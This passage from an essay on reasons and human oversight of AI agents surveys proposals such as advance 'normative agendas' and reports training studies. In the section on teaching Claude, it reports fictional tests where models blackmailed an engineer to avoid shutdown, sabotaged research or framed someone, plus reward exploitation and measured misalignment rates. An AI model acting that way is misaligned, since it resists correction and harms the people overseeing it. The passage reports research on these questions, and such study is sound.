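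The 2024 agent would have picked between the two at random, so this is an improvement. But it leaves the hardest moral choice to the part of the system that pursues the task, which GRACE was supposed to constrain. Oddly, the privacy rule is also defeated when the assistant follows the patient's wish and reports nothing, so the assistant is no longer bound to protect the location even though there is no reason to disclose it. This happens because in Horty's logic a rule can defeat another even if the agent doesn't act on the defeating rule.

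A person or a program also has to decide whether a message reveals a foreseeable harm. This may require a neural network, whose judgement can be as hard to inspect as the decisions GRACE was meant to make transparent. Jahn and colleagues mention early implementations for reinforcement learning and language models, but they have not yet evaluated the full system, including how well it learns from real human advisers.

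### Instructions as defeasible reasons

Another proposal, in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), starts with the person who gives an AI agent its instructions. In the paper's example, she leads a research group, and her AI secretary answers messages and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The secretary saves her little work if she approves every action, but if she only reviews the overall pattern later, it may already have done harm.

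They propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance. It sets out the secretary's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should take into account and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what the secretary does and revises the agenda.

On this proposal, the agenda is a set of defeasible reasons rather than a closed list of rules. For example, the secretary may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Inspection can also uncover reasons she never wrote down. Over a week, the secretary might have a good reason for each refusal, yet mostly turn away students because they tend to ask for meetings at short notice. This pattern conflicts with her commitment to mentoring, even though no single refusal does.

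Treating every instruction as defeasible would be risky. A ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts is useful partly because the secretary can't reason its way around it. Such a ban resembles one of Raz's exclusionary reasons more than an ordinary reason that other reasons might outweigh. The proposal reduces the risk by adding technical barriers that restrict the secretary whatever it concludes, so some of the agenda works as fixed rules.

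The proposal also has to explain whose reasons the secretary should follow. Herman Veluwenkamp has pointed out that if a reason belongs to everyone, following it doesn't show that the system is under any particular person's control. Broome raised the same problem of ownership in the case of the criminal Alex. On the 2026 account, the leader's roles make the reasons hers. Confidentiality is a reason for her as a member of her institution, and mentoring is one for her as a supervisor. This answer works for one person with clear roles, and the paper limits its account to such cases.

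Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also appealed to roles, but they wanted the people affected to negotiate the standards. Here the leader writes them, though others can still object and demand an explanation from her. In 2025, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling took a similar view to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, arguing that the principles for AI systems should come from fair procedures and be open to public justification.

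The secretary is supposed to *track* the leader's reasons, meaning that it would behave differently if the reasons were different. Tracking reasons is weaker than responding to them as reasons. A thermostat would behave differently if the room were warmer, but it doesn't act for a reason. Tracking may be enough for oversight, since the proposal makes the leader answerable for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. Jahn and colleagues likewise design their system *as if* it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one.

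The difference still matters in unfamiliar cases. A secretary that reacts only to the word "confidential" would track confidentiality as long as everyone labels their documents, and fail when someone forgets. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and others, in which language models did well on neatly presented moral problems but struggled to pick out the relevant features in messier ones, a kind of failure that a good agenda wouldn't prevent.

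### Teaching a language model why

Developers can also try to teach reasons to the language model itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with its Claude models. The explanations in the training data give considerations for and against actions, though the paper doesn't define reasons as philosophers do.

Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that offered an unethical way to achieve a goal. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved, averaging over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

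| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much more when they included ethical reasoning. The most efficient data showed Claude advising a user who faced a dilemma, although this data looked least like the tests, in which Claude itself has to act.

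These results don't isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. But the rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. Test results also improved faster when the researchers added varied instructions and unused tools to ordinary safety exercises, which suggests that variety helps too.

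In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on scenarios close to the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of those audits, and this result is the best evidence that the training taught something more general than how to pass the tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and can't fully explain the results. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting badly designed rewards.

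*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives evidence that linking rules to values doesn't always help. It compares versions of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, that learned rules in different forms. After reinforcement learning on a constitution, 40.5 per cent of answers showed subtle misalignment when the rules were grounded in values, compared with 32.5 per cent for bare rules and 1 per cent for the original model. None of the versions showed egregious misalignment. The models and training differ from Anthropic's, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's findings.

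A model can also give good reasons without acting on them. The biased hirer described earlier could truthfully cite candidate A's skills, even though bias decided the matter. Claude's explanations to users might likewise improve without the reasons in them guiding its choices. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, a model's answers differed depending on whether they asked it about Claude's beliefs or its own. The better behaviour in unfamiliar tests, however, shows that training changed more than the explanations. To find out whether a model acts on the reasons it gives, researchers could change the facts it cites, keep everything else the same and see whether its choice changes.
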